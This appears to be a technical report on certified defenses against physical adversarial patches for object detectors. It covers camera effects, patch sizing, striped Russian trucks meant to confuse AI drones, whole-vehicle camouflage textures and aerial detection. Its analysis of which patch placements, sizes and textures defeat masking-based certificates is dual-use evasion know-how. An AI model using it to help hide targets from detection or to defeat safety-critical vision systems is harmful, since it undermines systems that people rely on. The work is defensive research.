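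Attackers can make up some of this loss by designing the patch for the printer and the camera. *TRAP* (2026), an attack on robot-control models, uses a photographed colour board to predict how each printed colour will look in the image. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) optimizes its patterns through the physical process, approximating gradients where none exist. These patterns were too faint for people to notice but reduced a model's accuracy to zero. Weak results from a patch designed only on a computer therefore do not show how strong a printed patch can be.

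### What a less cautious proof could recover

Xiang and colleagues suggest that future defenses could use physical limits on patches to improve on ObjectSeeker's over-conservative certificates. ObjectSeeker's own proof cannot use these limits because it relies on masked copies of the image in which a mask hides the whole patch, and those copies are the same whether the patch is vivid or dull. If the detector misses a truck in all of those copies, limiting the patch to duller ink does not make the truck certifiable.

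A proof can benefit from physical limits only if it uses copies in which the patch is visible. Interval bound propagation, the method behind the first patch certificate, could do this. In the earlier example of a neuron that computes 2a − b, the output could range from 0.2 to 1.2. If printing and lighting keep the patch pixel b between 0.1 and 0.8, the output lies between 0.4 and 1.1, a range 30% narrower. But so far the method has worked mainly on small images.

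The possible gain is also limited. With YOLOR on VOC, ObjectSeeker certifies 18.0% of objects against over-patches at a setting where it finds 80% of objects without an attack, so accounting for physical limits could recover roughly 60 points at most. The gain would probably be far smaller, because any printer can produce a plain grey sheet, and no defense can certify an object that the sheet covers completely. The defender would also have to guess what equipment the attacker has. A proof based on one printer's colours does not apply to better ink or an illuminated screen, so the extra caution about colour seems worth keeping.

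Distance weakened the decals more than the choice of colours did. From almost straight above, the printable decal's success rate against one segmentation model fell from 69.1% at 19–30 metres to 3.6% at 50–63 metres. Pixel certificates account for much of this effect, because the image doesn't capture detail finer than a pixel. From 40 metres, the decal's 256×256 printed cells cover about 36×36 pixels, so the defender has a smaller region to certify.

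### Adding a margin for blur

Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, describe how a camera turns a scene into the image a model receives. Light passes through the lens to a sensor that usually records only one colour at each pixel. A processor fills in the missing colours from neighbouring pixels, adjusts brightness and colour, removes noise, and often resizes and compresses the image. Software may then use the processed image to change the exposure.

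*Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) criticizes earlier physical attacks for assuming that a pattern passes through the camera's processing intact, and presents attacks that exploit the processing in a particular type of camera. A patch certificate also covers these attacks, but only if all their effects stay inside the certified region.

If a patch is 32 pixels wide in a 224×224 image and blur spreads its edges by 3 pixels on each side, the attacker influences a square 38 pixels wide. PatchCleanser's masks for a 32-pixel patch are 64 pixels wide and start 33 pixels apart. At about a quarter of the possible positions, no single mask covers the whole blurred patch, so the certificate no longer holds.

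To repair it, the defender sets the patch width to 38. With six mask positions per axis, the stride s and mask width m become

s = ⌈(224 − 38 + 1) / 6⌉ = 32

m = 38 + 32 − 1 = 69

The defense still uses 36 masks, so it takes no longer to run, but each mask hides 16% more of the image. The enlarged patch covers 2.9% of the image instead of 2%. Certified accuracy on ImageNet should therefore fall from 62.1% to about 59%, the figure Xiang and colleagues measured for a 3% patch.

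A patch-size margin also requires only small changes in other defenses. ObjectSeeker keeps the same masks, and the evaluator only has to repeat the geometric check with a larger patch. In derandomized smoothing with vertical bands, six extra columns of patch width can corrupt six more votes, so the winning label needs a lead 12 votes larger.

The margin has to be wide enough for the worst blur the camera will produce. A truck crossing the view at 15 metres per second moves 15 centimetres during a 10-millisecond exposure. At 20 metres, a wide-angle camera with 1,280 pixels across smears a patch on the truck over about 5 extra pixels.

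### Effects that reach the rest of the image

A margin works only if the patch's influence stays nearby. The table shows how far the main optical and camera effects can carry it.

| Effect | Pixels that the patch can influence | Does a margin repair the proof? |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus and motion blur | A strip around the patch | Yes, if it fits the worst blur |
| Filling in missing colours | Close neighbours | Yes |
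| Resizing | Close neighbours | Yes, and so does masking before resizing |
| JPEG compression at a fixed quality | Blocks of 8×8 or 16×16 pixels that the patch touches | Yes, with about 16 pixels |
| Compression to a fixed file size | Whole image | No |
| Shadow of a raised panel | Surfaces beside or behind the panel | Only if the shadow falls close to the panel |
| Reflection in a window or wet road | A second region | No, it takes a two-patch certificate |
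| Lens flare | Spots or haze across much of the image | No |
| Automatic exposure and colour correction | Whole image | No |

A camera might keep the average brightness of its images at 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing a patch that covers 1% of the image from black to white raises the average by up to 0.01, and the camera compensates by darkening the image by about 2.5%. Every pixel changes, so no mask can remove the effect. Colour correction based on the image's average colour can spread a patch's influence in the same way, as can automatic gain control in thermal cameras.

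Defenses against small changes to every pixel are of little use here because the changes add up. Shifting all three colour values of every pixel by 0.01 in a 1280×720 image produces a change with an L2 norm of about 17. The *LipSSD* experiments went no higher than 3.

Exposure has a better repair, because once a mask hides the patch, the attacker can affect the remaining pixels only through one number, the overall brightness. An evaluator could repeat ObjectSeeker's check on the clean image at many brightness levels within the 2.5% range and certify only the objects that pass at all of them. Levels between the tested ones would still lack a proof, but the steps could be very small. Simple colour correction adds two or three more numbers for the attacker to control. Flare is harder to handle because its shape depends on the light's position and brightness.

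Locking the camera's exposure and colour settings prevents the problem. Schack and colleagues fixed the exposure in their brightness tests so that the camera would not adapt. Outdoors, however, a camera with fixed exposure loses detail in bright sun or deep shade, and the detector may then miss objects even without a patch.

### From percent of the image to square metres

Published certificates give the patch size as a percentage of the image, but a printed sheet has a size in metres. For a flat sheet facing the camera,

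width in metres = width in pixels × distance in metres / focal length in pixels

The simulated drone camera in Shrestha and colleagues' experiments has an 84° field of view and produces images of 1280×720 pixels, which gives a focal length of 711 pixels. A square patch covering 1% of the image is 96 pixels wide. At a distance of 20 metres, its physical width is 96 × 20 / 711 = 2.7 metres.

| Distance | Width of a 1% patch | Share of the image that a 2-metre-square sheet covers |
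|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 0.7 m | 8.8% |
| 10 m | 1.4 m | 2.2% |
| 20 m | 2.7 m | 0.55% |
| 40 m | 5.4 m | 0.14% |
| 60 m | 8.1 m | 0.06% |

The area of printed sheet that a 1% certificate covers grows with the square of the distance from the camera, from 1.8 square metres at 10 metres to 66 square metres at 60 metres. Doubling the focal length has the same effect as halving the distance.

A 2-metre-square sheet whose edges line up with the image's fits inside the 1% square if the camera is at least about 15 metres away. If the sheet is turned by 45°, it needs a square 2.8 metres wide, and the minimum distance rises to 21 metres. Tilting the sheet away from the camera makes it look smaller, so the worst case to plan for is a sheet that faces the camera directly.

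At long range, a 1% patch is an unreasonably strong threat model. At 60 metres, it would be 8 metres wide and could cover an entire truck, while the 2-metre sheet is only 24 pixels wide. It is better to fix the patch size in metres and convert it to pixels for each distance.

Attackers also have to allow for changes in apparent size. In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed printed clothing to hide people from detectors on drones. In simulation, it succeeded 93.0% of the time when they trained the pattern at several sizes, but only 59.0% when they trained it without varying the size.

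### Tests with printed patches and real cameras

Reducing an object's size and its distance by the same factor leaves its width in pixels unchanged. Shrestha and colleagues used this to test their decals on two die-cast model vehicles, photographing each with and without a decal from the same position. In 21 pairs of photographs, at distances equivalent to heights of about 21 to 49 metres, the decal never hid the vehicle from the detector. With 95% confidence, the true success rate is at most

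1 − 0.05^(1/21) = 0.133, or 13.3%

That limit is still above the reported simulated success rate of 12.1%, so the test was too small to establish a gap between simulation and reality. The 21 pairs exclude a closer equivalent range, at which the decal succeeded in one of two usable photographs.

Printed patterns that cover more of the target can hide it much better. In *AdvTiles*, Wang, Long and colleagues (2026) printed camouflage across a person's whole outfit, and it hid the wearer more than 90% of the time at most viewing angles. Such a pattern leaves little of the person uncovered for a masking defense to use.

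Most evidence for certified detectors comes from clean or digitally edited photographs. Zheng and colleagues tested ObjectSeeker and DetectorGuard on edited photographs, separately from their iPhone test. The *APRICOT* photographs show real printed patches, and *PAD* (2024) reports that its empirical defense cut the patches' success rate to 2.27%. But those patches cause detectors to report objects that aren't there, so they cannot test a certificate against attacks that hide real objects.

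A camera test could check the proof's assumption that a patch doesn't change pixels outside the assumed region. The tester could photograph a scene from a tripod with a white sheet, a black sheet and a mirror in turn at the patch's position, and compare the pixels outside that region. Repeated photographs of the unchanged scene would show how much those pixels vary from sensor noise alone. If the sheets or the mirror cause differences larger than the noise near the region, the defender needs a wider margin. If the differences extend across the image, the defender has to lock the camera's settings or include the global change in the certificate.

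## Striped trucks: patterns that cover a whole vehicle

In late May 2026, photographs of Russian military trucks painted with bold white stripes began circulating on social media. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, identified two makes of heavy truck, Ural and KAMAZ, and at least two patterns, roughly straight zebra stripes and leaf-like swirls. Both patterns cover most of the truck's exterior, including the wheels and tires. It is unclear whether the white paint is applied directly over the usual dark green or over a layer of black.

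The purpose of the stripes is inferred, but the inference is well supported. Russian military bloggers described the stripes as a way to confuse Ukrainian drones, in particular the US-made Hornet, which uses AI to help with targeting in the last phase of its flight. In Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a reprint of a France 24 article, the drone-warfare specialist James Patton Rogers called this purpose almost certain, since supply trucks are among the most important targets of the war.

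There is much less evidence that the stripes work. The press reports contain opinions but no test of a detector on striped trucks. One of the Russian bloggers doubted that the paint would affect modern algorithms. UNITED24 Media quoted a Ukrainian officer, Kolesnyk, as saying that the paint would not prevent strikes at all, but an officer in the war has reason to understate its effect. The closest precedent is from 2023, when Russia laid old tires on the wings of parked bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that many computer vision models have difficulty recognizing a plane covered this way.

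### How long a paint scheme would work

In Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, said the stripes likely push a truck "out of distribution", meaning that it no longer looks like the images from which the classifier learned. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy similarly explained in Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* that a model learns colours and markings along with shapes, and that Russian vehicles usually have the same colours and markings.

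Humphreys expected any one paint job to have a "brief shelf life". Ukraine would have to retrain its classifier on thousands of images of striped vehicles, and Russia could then change the pattern. *Zebra Trucks*, which Chapple wrote for Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, reported the same view from AI experts. Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defense innovation platform, said that Russian forces were continuously testing new camouflage and that Ukrainian developers were adapting to it.

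It is hard to tell which side this cycle favours. Repainting a truck is cheap, but Russia has to repaint each one, while developers can send one retrained model to every drone. They can also generate training images digitally instead of waiting for photographs. However, Newdick points out that nobody knows how hard it would be to keep up with an endless supply of new patterns.

The stripes could also backfire because nothing else on the battlefield looks like them, so Ukraine could train drones to target them. Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, warned in the France 24 article that overly aggressive training of this kind might make a system flag a logo on a civilian vehicle.

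People can see a striped truck more easily than a green one, and Brave1 says that a human always authorizes drone strikes. Hornet operators confirm or adjust targets that the onboard software may have picked out, and one operator can supervise several drones. The paint is most likely to help while the software is searching, because an operator watching several drones may never look at a truck the software has not marked.

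Existing proofs cannot certify a detector against patterns that cover a whole vehicle. Such a certificate would cover every pattern in advance, so defenders would no longer have to retrain the detector each time an attacker repaints a vehicle.

### Why full coverage defeats masking

The proof of a masking defense relies on copies of the image in which a mask hides every pixel the attacker controls. When a pattern covers the whole truck, the attacker controls every pixel that shows the truck, so none of the truck is visible in these copies.

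Now let x be the photograph of the truck, and let x₀ be the same photograph with the truck's pixels replaced by the road behind it. The two images differ only where v is 1, and the mask blanks all of those pixels, so

(1 − m) ⊙ x = (1 − m) ⊙ x₀

The detector receives the same input in both cases, so it must give the same output. If it reports a truck, it can only be relying on the surroundings, such as a shadow, wheel tracks, dust or the spacing of a convoy.

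Even if a mask fits the truck's outline exactly, the outline is not evidence of a truck, because it comes from the mask and not from the scene. The same mask leaves the same truck-shaped hole in a picture of an empty road, so a detector that recognized the hole as a truck would report one wherever the defense placed the mask.

Voting defenses have the same problem. The attacker can change every vote from a part of the image that contains any of the truck, and the remaining votes come from background alone.

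No other design can avoid the limit if the attacker may choose any pixel values, because the set of possible attacked images, A(x), then includes x₀, which shows an empty road. A defense that certifies the truck must report it in every image in A(x), including x₀. Reporting a truck in x₀ might be acceptable where the truck's shadow remains, since shadows rarely appear without the object that casts them. But tracks and dust persist after a truck has left, and a truck may cast no clear shadow under an overcast sky.

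Xiang and colleagues exclude this case from ObjectSeeker's threat model, which allows any reasonable patch size as long as the patch does not hide the entire object. Their reason is that not even a human can detect a completely invisible object. That applies to a truck behind a sheet, but not to a striped truck, which people can see clearly. The certificate fails for stripes because the threat model gives the attacker much more power than a painter has. Paint changes a truck's colours but leaves its outline, its height and the shape of its cab, whereas A(x) lets the attacker replace the painted area with any image.

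### A truck that fills a fifth of the image

Most published certificates are for patches covering 1% to 3% of the image. A truck 480 pixels long and 250 high fills 20% of an image of 1,000 by 600 pixels. A pattern over the whole truck therefore has 20 times the area of a 1% patch and about seven times the area of a 3% patch.

The table shows how much of the truck ObjectSeeker can leave visible in a copy that hides the entire pattern. Each figure is for the most favourable single mask with the default 30 lines in each direction, spaced 33 pixels apart horizontally and 20 vertically.

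| Pattern on the truck | Share of the image | Share of the truck | Truck left visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square in the middle | 1% | 5% | 42% |
| Square in the middle | 3% | 15% | 35% |
| Rear half | 10% | 50% | 44% |
| Central panel with the truck's proportions | 10% | 50% | 15% |
| Vertical stripes 20 pixels wide, with equal gaps | 10% | 50% | 3% |
| Whole truck | 20% | 100% | 0% |

Covering half the truck is not always worse than a small patch. A pattern over the rear half leaves slightly more of the truck visible after masking than the 1% square does, because a single mask can blank the rear and keep most of the front. A central panel leaves a frame of uncovered truck around it, but a half-image mask can keep only one side of that frame. Stripes break the uncovered half into pieces that the masks cannot isolate, as with other scattered elements.

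The stripe row may describe some of the Russian trucks. If the white paint goes directly onto factory green, the attacker controls only the white areas. Half the truck could then be free of the pattern, but ObjectSeeker would still have almost no usable view of the vehicle.

Even in the favourable case, the guarantee is modest. If the rear half of the truck carries a pattern and the detector draws a perfect box around the visible part of the front, the certificate guarantees a box covering slightly more than a quarter of the truck, because ObjectSeeker's pruning step can guarantee at most 60% of the masked box's area.

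More masks would make little difference. Xiang and colleagues tested patches on the object that covered from 1% to 100% of the image, and certified recall was much the same however many lines they used.

PatchCleanser certified 20.5% of ImageNet images against a patch covering 25% of the image. This is consistent with the limit because many objects in ImageNet fill more of the frame than the patch does, and a classifier can sometimes infer the label from the background. When a truck fits inside the patch, only the background can help.

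### Textures computed against a detector

The Russian stripes look hand-painted, and none of the reports suggests that anyone optimized them against a particular detector. Researchers have studied optimized patterns for whole vehicles for several years, using a computer model of a vehicle to search for a surface texture that makes a detector miss it.

*Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (Liang, Liang et al., 2025) explains that an attacker might prefer to cover a vehicle's entire surface because a patch on a flat surface works only from certain viewpoints, while a full texture can work from many angles. But the same texture has to fool the detector at every distance and from every side, and changes that help from one viewpoint may do harm from another.

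They evaluated their textures mainly in CARLA, a driving simulator, with different distances, angles, weather conditions and detectors. The attack's success rate was on average 13.46% higher than that of earlier methods across distances and 11.03% higher across angles. Real-world tests also supported the attack's effectiveness.

In *R-PGA*, Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue that such simulators are too crude. Earlier attacks often ignored or simplified lighting, and they aimed for good average performance, so a texture could still fail at particular combinations of angle, distance and light. Lou and colleagues reconstructed the scene from photographs and separated the colour of the vehicle's surface from the light falling on it. Compared with the best competing attack, their textures lowered average AP by a further 6.56% in digital tests and 6.12% in physical ones.

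These figures compare one attack with another, so they do not measure the total loss of AP relative to an unpainted vehicle. They show that attacks improved between 2025 and 2026, including in physical tests. Both works are about vehicle detection for self-driving cars, so they are only indirect evidence about military trucks seen from drones.

Transfer to other detectors matters more in war than in most laboratory tests, because a Russian painter is unlikely to have a copy of the model on a Ukrainian drone. Liang and colleagues report that their textures transfer to other detectors better than earlier ones did. Lou and colleagues tested transfer to two vision foundation models, large models trained for many image tasks. Keeping a detector secret therefore offers some protection against these textures, but not reliable protection.

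Retraining also works less well against optimized textures than against improvised stripes. A detector that has learned to recognize zebra stripes may continue to do so until Russia changes the pattern at random. But an attacker with access to the retrained model, or a similar one, can search for a new texture that exploits its remaining weaknesses. This difference doesn't affect a patch certificate, because its proof doesn't depend on how the attacker chose the colours.

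### Guarantees that do not depend on patch size

A certificate for a painted truck needs a threat model that lets the attacker cover the surface but restricts the result in some other way. It could limit how far the colours change, what paint can do, or how much of the vehicle the pattern covers.

**Limits on colour change.** Certificates against faint changes to every pixel already limit the total change to an image, but white stripes are far outside any such limit. If white paint raises each colour value by about 0.7 on half of the truck's 120,000 pixels, the total change is

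√(60,000 × 3 × 0.7²) ≈ 297

The *LipSSD* experiments stopped at a total change of 3. Spread evenly over the whole truck, that would allow each colour value to change by 0.005, or little more than one step on the usual 0 to 255 scale. A thin layer of dust could change the colours by more than that.

Liang and colleagues represent a vehicle as a three-dimensional shape wrapped in a texture, and a renderer calculates how it looks from each camera position. A defender could use the same representation as a threat model, in which the possible attacks are all the images the renderer can produce with an allowed texture on the truck's actual shape. This would limit the attacker to what paint can do. The same coat of paint would have to work from every viewpoint, and it could not remove the truck's outline or the shading on its surfaces.

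The difficulty is that a proof must cover every allowed texture. Suppose a painter divides one side of a truck, 8 metres by 3, into squares 15 centimetres wide and paints each one white or green. That gives about 1,070 squares and more than 10³²⁰ possible patterns. Interval bound propagation could cover all of them at once, but each square's range would run from dark green to white, so the bounds would be nearly as loose as for a patch with arbitrary content.

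Straight two-colour stripes are a smaller, more manageable family of patterns, defined only by a width, an angle and a starting point. With 20 widths, 36 angles and 20 starting points, there are 14,400 images to check for each viewpoint. At the speed of the detector in the ObjectSeeker experiments, checking them would take about four and a half minutes on one graphics card. Patterns between the tested ones would still lack a proof, although a fine enough grid would make a failure there unlikely. The larger problem is that the swirls in the 2026 photographs fall outside this family.

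Testing a random sample of patterns gives a different, statistical kind of assurance. If a detector finds the truck under all 299 randomly drawn patterns, the miss rate for patterns drawn in the same way is below 1% with 95% confidence. This would be useful against improvised paint jobs but not against an optimized texture, because an attacker who optimizes the texture searches for the rare patterns that a random sample is likely to leave out.

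A certificate could guarantee that the detector finds a truck as long as the pattern covers no more than, say, a quarter of it. ObjectSeeker can already certify this if the covered part is a single rectangle. The evaluator would set the patch size as a share of each object instead of the image and repeat the geometric check with the existing masked boxes. A graph of certified recall against the covered share would be more useful to a military user than the usual figure for a patch covering 1% of the image, because it would show how much of a vehicle an enemy has to cover before the guarantee no longer holds.

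If the attacker can choose any set of pixels, including stripes, the outlook is much worse. Levine and Feizi's earlier defense, which classifies an image from a few randomly chosen pixels, covers this kind of attack. If the pattern covers a share f of the image and the defense keeps k pixels in each copy, the chance that a copy contains none of the pattern is about (1 − f)^k. Even if every copy of the clean image gets the right label, more than half of the copies must miss the pattern:

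(1 − f)^k > 1/2

If stripes cover 10% of the image, k can be at most 6, and if they cover 20%, at most 3, which is too few pixels for any classifier to recognize a truck.

A guarantee for realistic paint would address the striped trucks most directly, but it needs proof methods that can use a vehicle's shape. The covered-share certificate is much less ambitious, and an evaluator could calculate it with existing software.

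### Netting and ordinary camouflage

Camouflage nets, branches and dull green paint are meant to hide a vehicle from both people and software. A certificate can only preserve a correct detection on a clean image. If a net hides the truck completely, the camera never records a clean view, so there is no correct detection to preserve.

An evaluator could photograph the truck without the net and treat the net as the attacker's pattern. The net would then cover every visible pixel, so the limit for full coverage would apply. Xiang and colleagues' exclusion is fully justified in this case, since a person looking at the image could not find the truck either.

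Certification may be possible when camouflage is partial. If the detector recognizes a truck under a loose net, ObjectSeeker can treat the netted truck as the clean object and certify that no additional patch can hide it. If the detector misses the truck, the remedy is better training data or another sensor. The same applies to ordinary green paint, which is normally included in the training data for military vehicle detectors.

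### What small-patch certificates offer a military user

If people review what the drones see, an attacker may do better with a small patch than with stripes over a whole truck. Stripes are conspicuous, and Newdick considers them useful only where no Ukrainian is likely to see them, even through a sensor. A panel a metre wide could pass for a sign or a piece of cargo, and a crew could remove or replace it in minutes. Certificates cover small patches, but they cannot deter attackers by forcing them to spend more, because the white paint for a whole truck costs little.

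In many situations the attacker also cannot repaint the object. For example, a self-driving supply truck in a convoy has to detect the friendly vehicle ahead of it. An enemy could leave a printed panel beside the road but could not easily paint the convoy. This is the far-patch case, in which ObjectSeeker certified up to 82% of KITTI objects. A guard camera at a depot faces a similar threat if intruders can reach the fence but not the vehicles the camera watches.

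The guarantee is much weaker when the enemy owns the target and can put a patch on it. Only about one KITTI object in ten had a certificate in that case, so a user looking for enemy trucks can't count on certificates even against a single panel.

Retraining and certification can still be combined. Once a detector has learned to recognize striped trucks, ObjectSeeker can use it with no change to ObjectSeeker's proof. A photograph of a striped truck can then serve as the clean image, so the stripes no longer count as the attack, and the certificate covers one further patch on or near the truck. The evaluator would have to add striped trucks to the test set and measure certified recall on them separately, because a detector may recognize a whole striped truck but not the third of it that a mask leaves visible.

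## Small vehicles seen from above

A certificate against a patch covering 1% of the image is useful only if the object is considerably larger than the patch, and a truck seen from high above is much smaller. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tests attacks on detectors trained on satellite images with a resolution of 0.3 metres per pixel. At that resolution, a truck 8 metres long and 2.5 metres wide measures about 27 by 8 pixels, or roughly 0.05% of a 640×640 image. A square patch covering 1% of that image would be 64 pixels wide, or 19 metres on the ground, so it could cover the truck and the vehicles parked around it.

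Ordinary test sets contain many objects smaller than the patch. Xiang and colleagues found that 47.2% of COCO objects and 9.7% of VOC objects take up less than 1% of the image. When they grouped VOC objects by size, ObjectSeeker's certified recall rose with size, most strongly for over-patches. Their smallest group included objects that take up as much as 5% of the image, almost a hundred times the truck's share.

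### Few lines cross a small truck

ObjectSeeker's masks are too coarse for the truck even if the patch is smaller. In a 640-pixel image, its 30 lines in each direction are 21 pixels apart (640/31, rounded up), or 6.3 metres on the ground. At about three-quarters of the truck's possible positions, only one line crosses its length. A line crosses its width at one position in three.

Suppose the truck fills columns 300 to 326, and the only line through it is at column 315. An attacker fixes a panel 1.2 metres square to the roof, where it covers columns 313 to 316. The nearest lines that do not cut the panel are at columns 294 and 336, both beyond the ends of the truck. Every masked copy that hides the panel therefore hides the whole truck, and no detector can find it in those copies. A certificate has to hold for every panel position, so it does not help that moving the panel two pixels to the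 left would leave 12 of the truck's 27 columns visible in one copy.

Two lines across the truck hardly help, because the attacker can cover either one. A mask along the other then leaves at most three columns of the truck unmasked, a width of less than a metre.

A patch on the ground is easier to remove. If it is more than 19 metres from the truck, some line always separates the two. At 2 metres, a line fits into the gap at only about one position in three.

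Lines 2 pixels apart would solve the geometric problem. That takes 319 lines in each direction and 4 × 319 = 1,276 masked copies. Even with the roof panel in the worst position, one copy would show 11 of the truck's 27 columns, but the detector would have to recognize a truck from a piece of 11 by 8 pixels. At the speed that Xiang and colleagues measured on eight graphics cards, the copies would take about 1.2 seconds per image, compared with 0.12 seconds for the default lines.

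### Enlarged tiles and sharper images

Another option is to cut the image into tiles and enlarge each one before running the defense. When a tile of 160×160 pixels is enlarged four times, the truck measures 107 by 33 pixels. The lines are still 21 pixels apart, but that is now only 1.6 metres on the ground. Neighbouring tiles have to overlap by about 30 pixels, measured before enlargement, so that at least one contains the whole truck, whatever its orientation.

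A tile also works as a mask, because nothing outside it can affect what the detector finds inside. If some tile contains the truck but none of the patch, the detector needs only one run on that tile to find the truck. ObjectSeeker's pruning rule can then protect the resulting box as it would a box from any other masked copy.

Enlarging the image adds no detail, so the truck still consists of about 216 recorded pixels. At 0.075 metres per pixel, the truck would be recorded at 107 by 33 pixels. The simulated drone camera in Shrestha and colleagues' decal experiments would reach this resolution at a height of 53 metres instead of 213. A lens with four times the focal length would reach it from 213 metres, but each picture would cover only a sixteenth as much ground.

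The table compares these options for one square kilometre. The times assume eight graphics cards and ObjectSeeker's measured speed on 640-pixel images. The third column gives the share of the truck that the best mask leaves visible when the roof panel is in the worst position. Every row except the second uses the default number of lines.

| Approach | Truck as the detector receives it | Truck left visible | Detector runs | Time |
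|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default lines | 27×8 pixels | 0% | 4,356 | 4 seconds |
| Lines 2 pixels apart | 27×8 pixels | 41% | 45,972 | 44 seconds |
| 160-pixel tiles, enlarged 4 times | 107×33 pixels | 30% | 81,796 | 79 seconds |
| 80-pixel tiles, enlarged 8 times | 213×67 pixels | 35% | 543,169 | 9 minutes |
| Images at 0.075 metres per pixel | 107×33 pixels | 30% | 81,796 | 79 seconds |

Sharper images are probably the best choice where the operator can get them. They leave slightly less of the truck visible than closely spaced lines do, but the visible part contains about 1,000 recorded pixels instead of 88. The computation would take a little over two hours for 100 square kilometres. An analyst working with existing satellite images has only the first four options, and nobody appears to have measured certified recall for any of them.

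### Patch limits in proportion to the vehicle

The 1.2-metre panel covers about 7% of the truck but only 0.004% of the image, so a limit set as a share of the vehicle, as for partly painted trucks, is much more realistic than one set at 1% of the image. This limit adds no computing time, but it doesn't move the masks, so the default lines still fail against the panel. A defender would also need closer lines, tiles or sharper images.

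With lines 2 pixels apart, the limit could be fairly generous. A band across a quarter of the truck's length would be about 7 pixels wide, and the best mask would still leave 10 of the 27 columns visible.

The margin for camera effects must be larger relative to such a small vehicle. One pixel of blur on each side enlarges the panel from 4×4 to 6×6 pixels, more than doubling its area. JPEG compression can spread the panel's influence further. If the panel lies where four 16×16-pixel blocks meet, it can influence 32×32 pixels, which may contain the entire truck. The detector should therefore work on uncompressed images, because the certificate may not apply to compressed ones.

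### Patch attacks on aerial detectors

The first attacks on aerial detectors were digital. *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020) used DOTA, a collection of about 2,800 images from Google Earth and satellites, cut into squares of 1,024 pixels. In one arrangement, an optimized patch lowered the YOLOv2 detector's average precision (AP) by 23.6% compared with a patch of random noise.

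Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, printed adversarial patterns and placed them on and around real cars. One design was a sheet of 1.19 by 0.84 metres on the roof. The other was a set of three strips on the ground, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide, enclosing the car on three sides. They filmed a side street from a height of 40 metres and a car park from a drone at 60 metres, and tested the patterns against a YOLOv3 detector trained on overhead images of cars.

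In the side street, the roof sheet reduced the detector's average confidence that a car was present to between 20% and 34% of its normal value. The strips reduced it to 43% for one car and 75% for another. In the car park, the roof sheet reduced it to between 21% and 75%, depending on the car and the light. These figures measure confidence, not detection rates, and a car with three-quarters of its normal score may still be well above the usual threshold of 0.5.

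On edited images, the strips had lowered confidence more than the roof sheet. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, suggest that small placement errors and changes in viewpoint weaken patterns on the ground, whereas a roof patch moves with the car. In their own digital tests, AP fell from 56.2% to 6.0% with a roof patch, 7.5% with three strips and 10.9% with strips on two sides. Random patterns in the same places lowered it to 20.0%, 27.3% and 39.7%. Covering part of a small car or its surroundings therefore causes much of the drop, even when the pattern isn't optimized.

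Hartnett and colleagues fixed printed patches 1.2 metres square to a Jeep in the California desert, laid others on the ground, and filmed 22 video sequences from a drone, mostly at about 120 metres. They found no frame in which a patch worked as intended, although digital patches had worked on images of the same scene. They concluded that the real-world threat may be overstated.

That conclusion seems too broad, because the printed patches were much smaller than the digital ones. A digital patch 160 pixels wide would measure 48 metres on the ground at 0.3 metres per pixel, about 40 times the width of the printed sheet. Hartnett and colleagues found that shrinking one digital patch to 89.5% of its size removed its effect. They optimized only one patch for varying sizes, and only between half and twice the original. Du and colleagues trained theirs at roughly the size the print would have in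 the picture, using images of the streets where they would test it. An attacker who knows the camera's height can do the same.

Low resolution still gives some protection against printed patterns. At 0.3 metres per pixel, the strips would be less than one pixel wide, and the roof sheet would cover about 4 by 3 pixels, too few for an elaborate design.

Some attacks, such as *CBA* (2023), place a pattern on the background around the vehicle and leave the vehicle itself untouched. Others cover the whole vehicle. Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026) report in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* that such camouflage lowered AP by more than 38% in tests that included overhead images.

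### An empirical defense for aerial detectors

In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to withstand roof patches using fewer than 1,000 labelled images. They blackened everything outside the cars' boxes in the training images and put patches of random pixels on the cars. Later in training, they mixed in ordinary images so that the detector would not report every area that was not black.

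ARMOR made the detector substantially more robust to patches but did not guarantee robustness. With a printed patch on the car's roof, the undefended detector's average confidence in the car was 0.01. Ordinary training on images of the site raised it to 0.38, and ARMOR raised it to 0.75. Against digital patches optimized for the defended detector, ARMOR averaged 0.62, but a stronger version of the attack lowered this to 0.48, just below the usual threshold.

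ARMOR might also help with certification, because a detector trained on cars surrounded by black might perform better on half-blank images like ObjectSeeker's. But ObjectSeeker's masks often cut through the vehicle, so the training images would also have to include partly blackened cars.

### What a certified aerial test would have to measure

No published work appears to report certified recall against patches on an aerial dataset. *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection* (2023) tested detectors trained on DOTA against four patch attacks, with patches placed both on and outside the targets, but the tests were empirical. In August 2026, Wang and colleagues still described certified defenses as rare in object detection.

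A useful test would report certified recall by the vehicle's size in pixels, and give the patch size in metres or as a share of the vehicle. The distance between the patch and the vehicle should also be in metres, because the usual boundary for a far-patch, a tenth of the image, is 19 metres in the truck example but less than 5 metres in a 640-pixel image at the sharper resolution. Strips around a vehicle need a separate test, since they count as several patches.

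The test should also count false detections over a whole scene. If the detector confidently reported a truck that wasn't there once in every 10,000 runs, the 81,796 runs for a square kilometre could produce about eight false trucks. Pruning would merge some of them, but how many would remain cannot be predicted from the published AP figures for photographs.

Small errors in a box's position also matter more for small vehicles. If a box of the right size is 3 pixels (about a metre) off both horizontally and vertically, its IoU with the truck is 0.38 and it counts as an error under AP. The same box would satisfy ObjectSeeker's usual certificate. Reporting certified recall at several IoU thresholds would show how precisely the defense locates vehicles.

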